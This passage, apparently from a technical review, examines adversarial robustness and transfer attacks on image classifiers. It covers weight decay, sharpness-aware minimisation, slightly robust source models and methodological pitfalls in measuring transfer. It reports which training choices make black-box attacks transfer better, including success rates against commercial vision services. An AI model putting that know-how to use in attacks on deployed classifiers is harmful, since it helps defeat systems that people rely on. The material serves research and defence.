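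*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) suggests how a larger weight penalty could make a network harder to fool. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each one. Local complexity measures how densely these regions are packed around the data. Late in training, local complexity falls and robustness to adversarial examples improves, on digits, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. In a small network trained on part of MNIST, local complexity fell earlier when weight decay was larger. That experiment did not measure robustness, so the link between the weight penalty and the minimum norm of an adversarial perturbation remains indirect.

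Zimmer and Karame included weight decay among the training settings they studied in 2025, but their main result concerns the learning rate. Raising the learning rate improved robustness by up to 28% against query-based attacks, which submit many altered images to the model and use its outputs. They attribute this to the higher learning rate making the model smoother. In a network with batch normalisation, a larger weight penalty also raises the effective learning rate, so it might improve robustness in the same way, but this is only an inference from the learning-rate results.

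The boundary measurements that Paiton and colleagues published in November 2026 are closer to the 2013 quantity because they are estimated minimum L2 norms. Adversarial training pushed the boundary away from the data and flattened it. But the study's two main architectures differed in several training settings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the weight penalty.

The theory is about the minimum norm of an adversarial perturbation, but the best recent experiments on weight decay report accuracy at one perturbation budget. None of these studies repeats the 2013 experiment on a modern network by training one architecture with several penalties and estimating the minimum norm for each.

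### How far to trust an estimated minimum

Such an experiment would also have to account for attacks giving only an upper bound on the minimum perturbation. Suppose an attack finds a perturbation of length 1.2 on a strongly penalised network and one of length 1.0 on a weakly penalised network. The first network looks 20% harder to fool. But if the attack's result was further from the minimum on the first network, the true minima could be 0.7 and 0.9, which would make the first network easier to fool.

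For small networks, a verifier can find the exact size of the minimum adversarial perturbation. Each rectified unit is either on or off, and once that pattern is fixed, the network is linear and the shortest perturbation within the pattern is easy to compute. With 100 hidden units there are 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, too many to check individually, but a verifier can rule out large groups at once. Given a length, it either finds a shorter perturbation that changes the network's answer or proves that none exists. Repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths then closes in on the minimum. Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill used this method on a small digit-recognition network in 2017. Paiton and colleagues call an exact solution infeasible for deep networks and treat their own distances as upper bounds.

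Gradient masking is a particularly serious source of error. It makes a model's gradients useless to an attack even though small fooling perturbations still exist, so the attack fails or finds a larger perturbation than necessary. A weight penalty can change the amount of masking without moving the decision boundary. If a network gives the correct answer a score of 10, the slope of the logistic loss is about 0.00005. If larger weights raise the score to 1,000, the slope is so small that a computer rounds it to zero, and an attack that follows the loss has no direction to move in. The network with large weights then looks robust. Weight decay would keep the score lower and let the attack work, so a careless experimenter would conclude that the penalty had made the network easier to fool.

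An attack can be checked by multiplying all the weights of a trained bias-free network by a positive constant. This can't change the true minimum norm of an adversarial perturbation, so an attack is unreliable if its estimate changes. Attacks that use scores instead of the loss pass this check more easily. DeepFool, for instance, divides a gap in scores by its gradient, so the constant cancels.

*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* recommends another check from Athalye and colleagues, which is to raise the perturbation budget until accuracy falls to zero. With a large enough budget, an attacker can turn any image into one of another class, so if a model still classifies some images correctly, the attack must be failing for some reason other than robustness. Query-based attacks don't use gradients, but they also overestimate robustness if they run out of queries.

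The attack must also target the complete model. Gu and Rigazio trained an autoencoder to clean up adversarial examples and put it in front of their 100-100-10 network. The error on the old adversarial examples fell from 99.9% to 2.3%. But when they attacked the autoencoder and the classifier together, the average distortion needed was 0.049, compared with 0.084 for the classifier alone, so the defended network was easier to fool.

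## Whether strongly regularised source models still attack better in deep networks

Demontis and colleagues advised attackers who can't see the target model to build perturbations on a strongly regularised source model, based on evidence from linear classifiers, SVMs and small networks. In the deep image classifiers where researchers have tested this, raising the weight penalty above its usual value did not make them better source models. Other forms of regularisation helped a great deal, apparently because they smooth the source's loss without turning its gradients away from the target's.

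### Seven weight decays in three ResNets

In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) tested whether strongly regularised source models attack better by varying the source's weight decay while keeping the targets fixed. They trained ResNets with 18, 50 and 101 layers on CIFAR-10, each with seven weight decays from 0.000005 to 0.005. The targets were ten networks of various architectures, all trained with a weight decay of 0.0005. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. Every target classified the attacked images correctly before they were altered, so the transfer rate excludes errors the targets would have made anyway.

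Stronger weight decay did not give better source models. For ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, the average transfer rate was highest with a weight decay of 0.0005, the same value used for the target models. For ResNet-18, it was highest with a weaker setting. Gubri and colleagues suggest that a small network needs weaker regularisation to approximate the larger networks it is used to attack.

This conflicts only partly with the 2019 advice. Some weight decay did help, since the two larger networks were better sources at 0.0005 than at any lower value. Demontis and colleagues compared only two settings of each model, so their results can't show whether the benefit keeps growing with stronger regularisation or peaks and then declines.

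### Training for flat minima

Gubri and colleagues found another kind of regularisation that did produce better sources. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights at which the loss is low and stays low when the weights change a little. Each training step has two parts. SAM first finds a nearby point where the loss is higher, by moving a distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

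e = ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

It then computes the gradient at that point and uses it to update the original weights:

new w = w − η (∇L(w + e) + λw)

The last term is ordinary weight decay, so a network trained with SAM has both.

The radius ρ determines how strongly SAM favours flat minima. Suppose one minimum has a loss of 0.01 and a curvature of 10, and another has a loss of 0.05 and a curvature of 1. Ordinary training favours the first because its loss is lower. At a distance ρ from a minimum, the loss is higher by half the curvature times ρ². With ρ = 0.05, the worst nearby losses are 0.023 and 0.051, so SAM also favours the first. With ρ = 0.3, they are 0.46 and 0.095, so SAM favours the second, flatter minimum.

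Adversarial examples made on a ResNet-50 trained with SAM at the usual radius of 0.05 fooled the CIFAR-10 targets 77.3% of the time, compared with 56.6% for those made on an ordinarily trained one. A much larger radius, given as 0.3 in the main text and 0.4 in the appendix, worked even better. In a separate set of runs, the large radius gave a transfer rate of 85.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 56.1% for ordinary training. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the rate was 48.8% with the large radius and 17.8% with ordinary training.

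Better accuracy can't explain this, because the large-radius network was about as accurate as the ordinary one on CIFAR-10 (94.6% against 94.5%) and slightly less accurate on ImageNet (74.5% against 75.7%).

Gubri and colleagues attribute the benefit to what happens late in training. They cut the learning rate tenfold after 50 passes through the data and again after 100. Transfer peaked within about five passes of the first cut, just as the loss abruptly became flatter with respect to the weights. The loss then grew sharper again and transfer declined, although accuracy on clean images improved. The peak moved when they moved the cut to a different pass, and there was no peak when they kept the learning rate constant. They conclude that ordinary training ends in deep, narrow holes in the loss surface, where what the network has learned is too specific to that network, and that SAM avoids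 these holes.

An older explanation for why early stopping improves transfer was that networks learn robust features first and non-robust ones later, so a source stopped early relies on more widely shared features. Gubri and colleagues tested this with the altered CIFAR-10 sets of Ilyas and colleagues, each containing mainly one kind of feature. Early stopping improved transfer from sources trained on either set, and to targets trained on either set. This counts against the explanation, because if the two kinds of feature had been displacing each other, transfer should have changed in opposite directions for the two sets.

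The experiments changed the training method and measured the result, which is strong evidence that SAM improves sources but weaker evidence that reduced sharpness is the reason. In a layer followed by batch normalisation, halving the weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged but quadruples the curvature of the loss with respect to those weights. The network then looks four times as sharp, but its input gradients are the same, and so are the attacks built on it. Weight decay can therefore make a batch-normalised network look sharper without changing the attacks built on it. Adaptive versions of SAM reduce this problem by scaling the neighbourhood to the size of the weights. One of them gave the highest transfer rates in the comparison, 85.7% on CIFAR-10 and 53.1% on ImageNet.

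### Slightly robust sources

In 2021 Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon proposed a different way to train source models, using adversarial training with tiny perturbations. Gubri and colleagues included such models in their comparison, limiting the L2 norm of the training perturbations to 0.025 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on ImageNet. An attack that changes every pixel by 4/255 has an L2 norm about 35 times as large as the CIFAR-10 limit and 61 times as large as the ImageNet limit, so these networks are only slightly robust.

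On ImageNet, the slightly robust source had a transfer rate of 49.7%, nearly three times that of ordinary training and about the same as SAM's. It was particularly good against vision transformers, which differ most from the ResNet source, and fooled one of them 17.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% for SAM and 1.8% for ordinary training.

On CIFAR-10 the benefit depended on the attacker's budget. These are average transfer rates over nine targets:

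| ResNet-50 source | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27% | 57% | 84% |
| Ordinary training, stopped early | 30% | 71% | 96% |
| Slight adversarial training | 20% | 64% | 95% |
| SAM with a large radius | 47% | 86% | 99% |

The slightly robust source was worse than the ordinary one against seven of the nine targets at the smallest budget, but better against all nine at the largest. Whether a study finds that robustness helps or harms a source can therefore depend on the budget it tests.

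Too much robustness in the source model can also reduce transfer. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang and colleagues found that transfer first rose and then fell as they increased the adversarial training budget. The same happened against commercial image-recognition services. With an attack budget of 8/255, attacks on Alibaba Cloud's service succeeded 18.6% of the time when made with an ordinary source, 35.0% with a source trained with an L2 budget of 1, and 15.6% with one trained with an L2 budget of 5.

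### Smoothness can cost alignment

Zhang and colleagues explain this rise and fall by two effects of adversarial training. It makes the loss smoother with respect to the input, and it gradually makes the source's gradients less aligned with the target's. Most of the gain in smoothness comes at small training budgets, but alignment keeps falling at larger ones.

They then tried four penalties that might smooth a source without changing its training data. Two penalise derivatives with respect to the input, and two penalise derivatives with respect to the weights. The sources were ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The transfer rates below are averages over four target architectures with an attack budget of 4/255.

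| Source training | What training penalises | Alignment with a VGG16 target, CIFAR-10 | Transfer, CIFAR-10 | Transfer, ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 0.141 | 55% | 11% |
| Input gradient penalty | length of the loss's input gradient | 0.139 | 60% | 23% |
| Input Jacobian penalty | how strongly the class scores respond to the pixels | 0.185 | 74% | 26% |
| Weight gradient penalty | squared length of the loss's gradient in the weights | 0.153 | 59% | 13% |
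| SAM | highest loss at nearby weights | 0.196 | 76% | 20% |
| SAM and input Jacobian penalty | both | 0.219 | 81% | 33% |

All four penalties improved transfer on average and generally made the loss smoother, but the smoothest source model was not always the best. The two input penalties smoothed the loss far more than SAM did, yet SAM produced better source models on CIFAR-10. The input penalties produced better ones on ImageNette. Combining SAM with the Jacobian penalty gave the highest average transfer on both datasets.

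On CIFAR-10, the three source models with the highest alignment also had the highest transfer rates. But the input gradient penalty raised transfer by about five points on CIFAR-10 while leaving alignment almost unchanged, which suggests that smoothness also helps transfer independently of alignment.

Smoothness helps transfer more at larger perturbation budgets. Across all their CIFAR-10 sources, Zhang and colleagues found that transfer at 4/255 correlated with alignment at 0.86 to 0.92, depending on the target, but with smoothness at only 0.42 to 0.61. At 16/255, the correlations were 0.59 to 0.82 for alignment and 0.70 to 0.77 for smoothness. This fits the Taylor expansion of the target's loss, in which curvature matters more as the perturbation gets longer.

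Label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly uncertain labels, is the clearest case against choosing a source model for its smoothness alone. It made the loss smoother on both datasets, but even at the lightest setting, transfer to a ResNet-50 target on CIFAR-10 fell from 54% to 33%. In the alignment measurements, label smoothing reduced the similarity between the source's gradients and VGG16's from 0.141 to 0.047.

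Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on altered images or labels generally reduces alignment, because the source then learns from a different data distribution than the target. Three other alterations, which mix images or blank out parts of them, also reduced alignment on CIFAR-10, by varying amounts. These results fit the hypothesis but don't show why adversarial training has the same effect.

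A defender can also train models to be less aligned. In 2019 Adam and colleagues trained pairs of models together with a penalty that pushed their input gradients apart, and fewer adversarial examples transferred between them. Their penalty and the input gradient penalty are both called gradient regularisation, but theirs widens the angle between two models' gradients, while the input gradient penalty shortens one model's gradient. An attacker who doesn't know the target can't reverse their penalty to increase alignment directly, because it requires both models' gradients.

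### Three recent tests of robust or simple sources

Two recent studies of adversarially robust sources seem to disagree. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found that robust sources are much worse than ordinary ones at fooling ordinary targets, while *Defense That Attacks* found that they are better. The table gives the targets' excess error in percentage points. For Fenaux and colleagues' robust sources, it uses the model with median robustness on each dataset.

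| Source → target | Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, budget 4/255 | *Defense That Attacks*, ImageNet, budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary → ordinary | 71 | 33 | 45 |
| Robust → ordinary | 21 | 8 | 52 |
| Ordinary → robust | 3 | 2 | 16 |
| Robust → robust | 9 | 4 | 51 |

Both studies found that robust sources are better against robust targets. Their results differ only for ordinary targets, and a likely reason is how robust the sources were compared with the size of the attack. *Defense That Attacks* trained its sources against changes of 2/255 and then attacked with changes of 16/255, eight times as large. Fenaux and colleagues took their robust models from a public benchmark that ranks defences against changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and attacked with changes of the same size, so many of their attacks were probably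 too weak to fool even the source.

LGV, one of the nine attacks that Fenaux and colleagues tried, supports this explanation. It first continues training the source at a high learning rate, without any defence. With LGV, the most robust CIFAR-10 source raised the error of ordinary targets by 89.5 points, nearly as much as an ordinary source did. Fenaux and colleagues believe the extra training removes much of the source's robustness.

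The two studies also used different attack methods and different models, so the budget may not be the only cause. A direct test would be to attack the same targets at several budgets, using sources with several degrees of robustness. Gubri and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments were close to this but covered only one degree of robustness. In them, whether the robust source attacked better did depend on the budget.

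In *Defense That Attacks*, the robust version of a source attacked better than the ordinary version in 27 of the 32 pairings with an ordinary target. In three of the five exceptions, the source and target belonged to the same architecture family. For example, attacks from an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.5%, while attacks from a robust DenseNet-121 reduced it to 12.0%. Closely related networks probably share enough detail that an ordinary source is already well aligned with the target.

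Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether the more robust of the defended models are better sources for attacks. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under direct attack, divided the ranking into tenths and drew one source at random from each. They then used these sources to attack the other defended models with each of their nine methods. The correlation between a source's robustness and its transfer rate ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 across the methods, and they concluded that a source's robustness matters little. But with only ten sources, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 in size to be significant at the 5% level, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. A rise and fall like the one Zhang and colleagues observed could also produce a correlation near zero.

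In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) studied simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. They took two versions of the image network from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. To strengthen the bias, they replaced the ReLU activations with smoother ones, which made the networks respond less to fine detail relative to broad patterns.

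The simpler sources were at most slightly better. Using the smoothest units in the ResNet-50 source lowered the ResNet-101 target's accuracy under a multi-step attack from 55.3% to 53.5%. With ResNet-101 as the source and ResNet-50 as the target, accuracy fell from 53.9% to 52.8%, and an intermediate setting made the source slightly worse than the original units did. Chang and colleagues measured each accuracy on 5,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the differences may be partly noise.

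The same change made the networks much easier to fool. ResNet-50's accuracy under a direct multi-step attack fell from 41.2% with the original units to 26.6% with the smoothest. In the 2019 experiments, the models that were harder to fool were also better sources, but here the model became easier to fool and, if anything, a slightly better source. A model's resistance to direct attack therefore doesn't reliably predict how well its adversarial examples transfer.

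### Why the 2019 result may not carry over

None of the 2025 studies varied weight decay, so the conflicting results on the weight penalty itself come from Gubri and colleagues' sweep and the 2019 experiments. The two sets of experiments differ in several ways, any of which could contribute to the conflict.

The most obvious difference between the 2019 networks and standard ResNets is batch normalisation. The 2019 networks had two hidden layers of plain rectified units, while standard ResNets normalise throughout, and with normalisation weight decay acts mainly by raising the effective learning rate. Transfer depends on the learning rate, since it peaks whenever the rate drops. Batch normalisation is therefore a plausible explanation, but testing it would require repeating the sweep on networks without normalisation, which Gubri and colleagues did not do.

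The range of penalties explains part of the conflict. Gubri and colleagues trained for 150 passes with a momentum of 0.9 and an initial learning rate of 0.1. Without the loss gradient to counteract it, weight decay would shrink a weight by only about a tenth at their lowest setting, but to about 1/50,000 of its initial size at the standard setting. Their sweep therefore runs from almost no penalty to ten times an already substantial one. Demontis and colleagues compared only weight decays of 0 and 0.01 in their small network, and may have seen just the rising part of a similar curve.

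Alternatively, the best source may be the one trained most like the target. The peaks for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 suggest this, but all the targets had the same weight decay, and 0.0005 may be a good setting for ResNets in general. Separating these explanations would require targets with different weight decays. Demontis and colleagues varied the target's penalty, and among their SVMs a strong penalty on the source helped more than matching the two penalties, so matching is not a general rule.

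Zhang and colleagues tested matching the source's training method to the target's for methods other than weight decay, with ResNet-18 sources and VGG16 targets on CIFAR-10. Against a strongly adversarially trained target, attacks from a source trained the same way succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 22% for an ordinary source. But against a target trained with label smoothing, attacks from the matching source succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 72% for the ordinary one. Matching also did worse than ordinary training for both methods that mix images. It seems to help when the target is robust, which agrees with the 2025 studies, but not in general.

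Gubri and colleagues suggest model size as the reason ResNet-18 attacked best with a lighter penalty than its targets had. The evidence is thin, since only one of three architectures behaved this way. The explanation also fits poorly with the 2019 results, where the networks were far smaller and a penalty helped. Size may matter only relative to the difficulty of the task, and telling 8s from 9s requires much less capacity than classifying photographs. The sweep included sources of three sizes but didn't compare small targets with large ones, so it can't show whether ResNet-18 needed a lighter penalty because its targets were larger.

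The training images may also matter. Demontis and colleagues trained their sources and targets on different digits, whereas Gubri and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the target's training data. In the linear case, this changes which penalty is best. A strong penalty helped the 2019 SVMs by removing the part of the source's weights that depended on its particular images. But two SVMs trained on the same images with the same C have the same weights, so their alignment is 1 and no other penalty on the source can improve it.

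Shared training images could explain why the best weight decay for the two larger ResNets matched that of their targets, although deep networks trained on the same data still differ because of their random starting weights. Testing this would require repeating the sweep with sources and targets trained on separate halves of CIFAR-10, similar to how Szegedy and colleagues split MNIST in 2013.

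## What a transfer experiment can show about shared vulnerability

A transfer rate measures how often perturbations made against one source model, with one attack and one budget, fool one target model. Concluding that two models share a weakness, or that a weight penalty protects against transferred attacks, requires comparing that rate with another, and it is easy to choose the wrong comparison.

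### Nearly identical penalties and poor transfer

Chen and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Regularized Ensembles and Transferability in Adversarial Learning*, tested whether different penalties stop attacks from transferring between deep networks. They started from a ResNet-20, a small residual network with 90.57% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and retrained it with five strengths of L1 penalty and five of L2. They did the same with a version that has a linear SVM as its last layer. All 20 regularised networks stayed above 89% accuracy. They then attacked the networks with DeepFool and gave the altered images to the others. (Their paper calls the attacked network the "target model". In the usual terms it is the source, and their "test models" are the targets.)

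Few of the adversarial examples transferred between networks with different penalties, and Chen and Vorobeychik concluded that different regularisers are a barrier to transfer.

One of their experiments undermines this conclusion. They compared three networks with L2 penalties of 5, 4.999999 and 4.9999999, and transfer was low between these too. The first two penalties differ by one part in five million, and 4.9999999 rounds to exactly 5 in the 32-bit numbers that most training software uses. The difference in penalty can't explain the low transfer between these networks.

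Retraining is a more likely cause, because random choices in each training run lead to a slightly different boundary. The attack is another, because DeepFool stops just past the source network's boundary. Chen and Vorobeychik similarly suggest that attacks that minimise noise exploit features peculiar to one network, and that retraining changes those features. They mention that two single-step gradient attacks gave similar patterns, which counts somewhat against DeepFool being the only cause, but they present results only for DeepFool.

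The missing comparison is in *TREND*, where ten ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10 have the same weight decay and differ only in their random seeds. These are the average transfer rates over all 90 ordered pairs:

| Attack | Mean L2 norm | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.18 | 3.9% |
| DeepFool | 0.41 | 5.5% |
| Carlini and Wagner, κ = 30 | 0.99 | 82.9% |
| Multi-step attack with a budget of 8/255 | 1.41 | 89.9% |

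DeepFool examples rarely transfer between two networks trained with the same penalty, but most examples with longer perturbations do. Someone using DeepFool on ResNet-18s with different penalties could therefore expect a transfer rate of about 5% even if the penalty had no effect.

### Errors that the attack did not cause

The target's own mistakes can inflate the measured transfer rate, as they did for some entries in the 2013 table. Chen and Vorobeychik counted images that the source already misclassified as adversarial examples, passed them to the target unchanged, and calculated the transfer rate over all 10,000 test images. By that measure, an attack that changed nothing would have a transfer rate of about 10%. Subtracting the ordinary errors would make their low rates even lower.

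The same problem probably affects a much larger benchmark. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks because the field had no standard way to compare them. Under common settings, some newer attacks did no better than older ones.

In one set of results, a basic multi-step attack built on a ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary VGG-16 36.5% of the time and an adversarially trained model 39.7% of the time. A stronger attack raised the VGG-16's rate to 84.7% but the adversarially trained model's to only 43.6%. The adversarially trained model would probably make most of its errors on clean images too.

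Using only images that both models classify correctly solves this, but leaves a choice of denominator for the transfer rate. According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), the most popular measure divides by the number of examples that fool the source. Suppose an attack fools the source on 400 of 1,000 images, and 200 of those 400 examples also fool the target. The transfer rate is 50% by this measure, but 20% if divided by all 1,000 images.

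A fair comparison of regularisation penalties scores every source network on the same images, including those on which the attack failed. At a fixed perturbation budget, an attack fails more often on a source that is harder to fool. The images on which it succeeds are likely to be the ones closest to a decision boundary, and they may also be easy cases for the target network.

Testing random noise of the same norm guards against another mistake, crediting the attack with errors that any change of that size would cause. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, ran this check on ImageNet networks and found that Gaussian noise transferred far worse than real attacks. But noise lacks the texture of an adversarial perturbation. A stricter check would add the perturbation computed for one image to a different image, which keeps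 the norm and texture but removes the fit to the image.

### Perturbations of equal length

As the one-way condition for linear classifiers showed, a minimum-norm attack favours sources that need longer perturbations.

*TREND* has a clear example in deep networks. It compares ResNet-18s trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and with Adam:

| Attack | SGD source, Adam target | Adam source, SGD target | Mean L2 norm on SGD source | Mean L2 norm on Adam source |
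|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, κ = 30 | 88.3% | 14.9% | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Multi-step attack with a budget of 8/255 | 91.6% | 95.3% | 1.41 | 1.43 |

The length of the perturbations is a simpler explanation for the asymmetry between the two sources than the optimiser, to which the paper attributes it. With the Carlini and Wagner attack, the SGD networks look like much better sources, but their perturbations are almost four times as long, and the advantage disappears when both sources have the same budget.

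The choice of attack can also reverse which architecture has the higher transfer rate. When source and target had the same architecture and were both trained with SGD, DeepFool examples transferred more often between VGG-11s (15.8%) than between ResNet-18s (5.5%). At the fixed budget, examples transferred more often between ResNet-18s (89.9%) than between VGG-11s (58.6%).

Comparing transfer rates at only one perturbation budget can make two sources look more similar than they are. When both rates are above 90%, there is little room for a difference, and at a very small budget both are close to zero. Testing several budgets avoids this problem.

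### Several seeds for each penalty

If an experiment trains only one network with each penalty, any difference between two networks could come from the penalty or from the random seed. Training several networks with each penalty makes it possible to measure the transfer rate between networks with the same penalty but different seeds, a baseline that Chen and Vorobeychik lacked.

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, came close to this comparison. They measured the similarity of two ImageNet classifiers by how well adversarial attacks transferred between them, using a perturbation budget of 8/255 and only images that both classified correctly. They trained 21 ResNet-50s that differed only in their seeds. For another 28, they also randomly chose the learning rate, its schedule and the weight decay, which ranged from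 0.1 to 5 times its usual value.

The similarity score is the logarithm of the transfer rate in percent. It was 4.23 for the first group (a transfer rate of roughly 69%) and 4.05 for the second (roughly 57%). For a small vision transformer, the scores were 4.21 (about 67%) and 4.22 (about 68%).

Hwang and colleagues conclude that these training settings contribute little to the diversity of models. That is fair compared with the effect of architecture, since the average score over 69 architectures corresponds to a rate of only about 15%. But the logarithm makes the drop of about 11 points between the ResNet-50 groups look smaller than it is. The drop could come from the learning rate rather than the weight decay, because the two varied together. The score also averages both directions of transfer, so it can't show whether a strongly penalised network is a better source or a harder target.

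### The same wrong answer

Two models can both misclassify a perturbed image for unrelated reasons. One way to test whether their errors are related is to check whether they give the same wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues tested transfer between three ResNets, a VGG-16 and a GoogLeNet, using 100 ImageNet photographs that all five classified correctly. The perturbations were large, with an RMS distortion of about 23 on the 255-step scale. Perturbations made for one network caused another to misclassify between 61% and 95% of the images, depending on the pair. The researchers then chose a wrong label for each image, unrelated to its content, and searched for a perturbation that made one network give that label. That network gave the chosen label every time, but the others gave it for at most 4 of the 100 images, and larger perturbations didn't increase transfer.

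Untargeted attacks accept any error, so a high transfer rate doesn't imply that the models mistake the image for the same thing. The models may still share such a mistake when targeted attacks fail to transfer, because an attack on a single network usually doesn't find the perturbations that push several networks towards the same label. When Liu and colleagues attacked four of their five networks together, the fifth gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of the images.

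Networks can also agree on a wrong label in untargeted attacks. As one picture of an anemone fish moved along VGG-16's input gradient, all three ResNets first changed their prediction to "orange", but their predictions differed further along.

The baseline for agreement has to allow for the wrong answers each model gives most often, as with the digit networks of Goodfellow and colleagues. If two CIFAR-10 networks both answer "cat" in 60% of their errors, they will agree at least 36% of the time when both are wrong, even if their errors are otherwise unrelated.

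### Predicting a single example

Average transfer rates also don't show how much transfer varies from one example to the next. Katzir and Elovici measured this variation by training 100 target networks that differed from the source network only in their initial weights. They made 100 adversarial examples from each test image, using an attack that stays close to the source's decision boundary.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
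|---|---|---|
| Test images | 1,000 | 100 |
| Examples that fooled a target, on average | 8% | 36% |
| Examples to which a target gave the source's wrong answer | 2% | 23% |

Much of the variation in transfer came from the images. On MNIST, an example's chance of fooling a target had a standard deviation of 0.18 across all examples, but only 0.02 among examples made from the same image. A hundred perturbations of one digit therefore give little more information about the average rate than one does. On CIFAR-10 the standard deviations were 0.45 and 0.19, so the direction of the perturbation mattered more there.

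Matching attacks on two CIFAR-10 sources that differed only in their initial weights either both transferred or both failed to transfer in 80% of cases, and in most of those cases both failed. When examples that fooled no target were excluded, the agreement fell to 27%, and to 14% when the target also had to give the intended wrong answer.

Katzir and Elovici conclude that attackers who can't tolerate a failure have little use for transfer, and that the danger to real systems is smaller than commonly believed. Their evidence is good for examples near the boundary, where a small shift of the target's boundary decides the outcome. It is weaker for longer perturbations, because an attacker who can accept a more visible change doesn't need to know as precisely where the boundary is.

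Average transfer rates are easier to predict than the transfer of individual examples. In *TREND*, the standard deviation across pairs of seeds was only 0.6 points for the DeepFool transfer rate between ResNet-18s and 1.1 points for the fixed-budget rate. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, predicted transfer rates from the similarity of two networks' internal responses with over 90% accuracy for some attacks, but the results varied between subsets of the data. So an experiment can measure a penalty's average effect quite precisely even if nobody can predict which examples will transfer.

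### Large budgets and overstated transfer

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) argues that common test conditions exaggerate transfer. Researchers often use untargeted attacks with a budget of 16/255, as the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues does. A change of that size may damage the image enough to cause errors in many models, even if the models share no particular weakness.

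They tested seven attacks built on an ordinary ResNet-50, using 500 images that all the models classified correctly. These are the highest average rates that any of the attacks reached on three other networks:

| Condition | Highest average transfer rate |
|---|---|
| Any wrong answer, budget 16/255 | 71.9% |
| Any wrong answer, budget 4/255 | 14.3% |
| A chosen wrong answer, budget 16/255 | 11.7% |
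| A chosen wrong answer, budget 4/255 | 0.3% |

The attacks still fooled the source nearly every time in most of these tests, so the low rates are mainly a failure to transfer.

The drop at the smaller budget doesn't prove that general damage caused the successes at 16/255. Under the fixed-budget condition for linear targets, a perturbation whose cosine with the shortest path to the boundary is 0.1 crosses a boundary 0.5 away at length 8 but not at length 2. Size alone also can't explain the 71.9% success rate, because a plain multi-step attack with the same 16/255 limit fooled the same networks only 6.2% of the time.

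The results show that a rate measured at 16/255 is weak evidence of the rate at 4/255. A test of whether two models share a weakness to barely visible changes should use the smaller budget, preferably alongside the larger one.

### Why low transfer does not show robustness

A target network can resist adversarial examples made on one source network and still be very easy to fool directly. DeepFool found adversarial examples for nearly every image on the ResNet-18s in *TREND*, but only 5.5% of them transferred. Nakkiran's deliberately non-transferable examples are a more extreme case.

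Wang, Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern between an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. With a plain multi-step attack at 4/255, examples built on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time, while a direct attack fooled it every time. Examples built on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 0.4% of the time, compared with 32.2% for a direct attack.

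Dividing the transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the target adjusts for differences in robustness. This gives 5.6% for the ordinary target and about 1% for the robust one. Both figures are low, so the robust network's resistance to direct attack can't be the only reason transfer fails. However, the ratio is only as reliable as the direct attack, and gradient masking can make that attack fail too.

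The choice of source network can greatly change the transfer rate. At 16/255, the plain attack fooled an ordinary vision transformer 3.0% of the time when built on an ordinary ResNet-50, and 71.4% of the time when built on an adversarially trained transformer. A defender who had tested only the ResNet-50 as a source would have badly underestimated the danger. Low transfer between networks with different penalties is likewise no evidence that the penalty protects either of them, because showing protection requires a direct attack and an estimate of the minimum perturbation norm.

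### What high transfer leaves open

High transfer at a modest budget, well above the rate for noise, shows that two models are vulnerable to some of the same changes, but not why. The models may rely on the same features, or their decision boundaries may run close together near the tested images for other reasons. The perturbations may also be so long that a slight alignment is enough for them to transfer.

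The ImageNet results of Liu and colleagues illustrate the last possibility. The input gradients of their five networks were almost perpendicular to one another, yet single steps along one network's gradient, with an RMS distortion of about 23, fooled the other networks 75% to 93% of the time.

These results are compatible because the steps are long. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an RMS distortion of 23 out of 255 is an L2 norm of about 35. Even if the cosine between the two gradients were only 0.02, which would look negligible in a table, a step of that length would move the image 0.7 along the target's gradient. Random noise of the same length would typically move it only about 0.09. If the boundary were 0.5 away and roughly flat, the attack would cross it but the noise would not.

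Liu and colleagues also drew the networks' decision boundaries on a plane through one image and found that the boundaries lined up well. That partly explains the transfer, but networks with similar boundaries can still use different internal features. Finding out whether the perturbations contain features that other models can use requires another kind of test, such as the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues.

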